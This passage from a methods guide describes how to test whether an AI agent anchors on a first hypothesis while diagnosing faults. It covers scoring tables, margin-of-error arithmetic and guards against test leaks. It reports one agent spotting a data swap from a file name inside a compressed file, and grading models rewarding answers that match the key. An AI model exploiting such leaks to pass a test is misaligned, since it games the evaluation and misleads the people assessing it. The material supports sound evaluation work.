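A builder with a small budget could start with five arms, all using the agent's own hypothesis: a neutral lead, a wrong lead with early evidence, a wrong lead with late evidence, a correct lead with the weak report, and a correct lead without it.

### What to score

| Score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Final effect of the first lead | Accuracy after a neutral lead minus accuracy after a wrong lead, at the end of session 6 |
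| Delay before revision | Number of tool results between the strong contrary evidence and the point where another cause takes the lead and keeps it for the rest of the session |
| Whether actions follow | Share of the agent's work after it revises its belief that still goes into the old cause |
| Wrongful abandonment | Share of runs that drop the correct lead after the weak report, minus the share in matching runs without it |

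The delay before revision applies only to runs in which the agent still favored the wrong hypothesis when the contrary evidence arrived. In some of these runs the agent will never revise, and an average that left them out would omit the worst cases of lock-in. A better measure is the share of these runs in which the agent had revised by the end of each later session.

To score actions separately, the builder needs to record tool calls as well as stated beliefs, as Geng and colleagues do. A little work on the old cause can be sensible, such as checking whether the rollback reached every server, but three more hours patching the leak would be harder to justify. Someone should therefore read a sample of these runs before calling the extra work a fault.

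The evaluation has to report wrongful abandonment alongside the other scores. An agent that drops every hypothesis at the first objection would show a small effect of the first lead and a short delay, so evaluators would see the problem only in its wrongful abandonment score. They can also compute the Martingale Score and the calibration slope from the same logs.

### A worked result

Suppose the test uses 40 separate cases in each arm. Agents find the right cause in 80% of cases after a neutral lead and in 50% after a wrong one. The difference is 30 points, and its 95% margin of error is

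1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/40) ≈ 0.20

or 20 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 50 points. That is enough to conclude that the wrong lead did harm, but not to say how much. With 160 cases per arm, the margin halves to 10 points.

Repeating a case measures how much the agent varies on one fault, but provides little evidence of how it would handle other faults. Running 40 cases four times each is therefore not equivalent to running 160 cases.

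Using the same 40 cases in both arms usually reduces the margin of error, because hard cases then affect both arms equally. Suppose agents solve 14 cases only after the neutral lead and two only after the wrong lead. The difference is still 30 points, but the margin of error falls to about 17 points.

Detecting a smaller effect takes more cases. Suppose 25% of agents drop the correct leading hypothesis after the weak report and 10% drop it without the report, a difference of 15 points. With 40 separate cases per arm, the margin of error on that difference is 16 points, so the test could not rule out chance.

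### How the test could mislead

| Problem | Guard |
|---|---|
| The agent recalls a known case | Inject new faults, invent the service names, and run the agent once without any data |
| Metadata reveal the edit | Have one program write every file, including the originals |
| The judge rewards the old answer | Give each version its own answer key, and test the judge on paired runs |
| The set-up hints that a twist is coming | Vary the timing, and include cases where the first lead is right and nothing contradicts it |

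If an agent does well on a case without any data, it is relying on something other than the evidence, and the case should be replaced. Leaks can be hard to spot. While developing their test, Zhang and Li found that one agent had discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file. Some of their original files also contained summaries calculated before the edit, which would have shown the agent the old evidence.

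Judges need as much testing as agents. When Zhang and Li gave a model the original answer key and asked it to grade runs on reversed data, a run that followed the evidence outscored one that ignored it only 12% of the time. Telling the judge that matching the key was not enough raised this to 83%. The agents' own reports also helped distinguish these runs. Agents said the data fully supported their answer in 84% of the runs that followed the reversed evidence, compared with 13% of those that kept the original answer.

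Hints are the hardest problem to remove. If contrary evidence always arrives in session 4, or always refutes the first lead, a model that recognises the pattern can prepare for it. Even asking the agent for probabilities right after the rollback result reveals that the result matters. The scaffold should therefore ask for probabilities at regular intervals in every arm, in a separate copy of the context.
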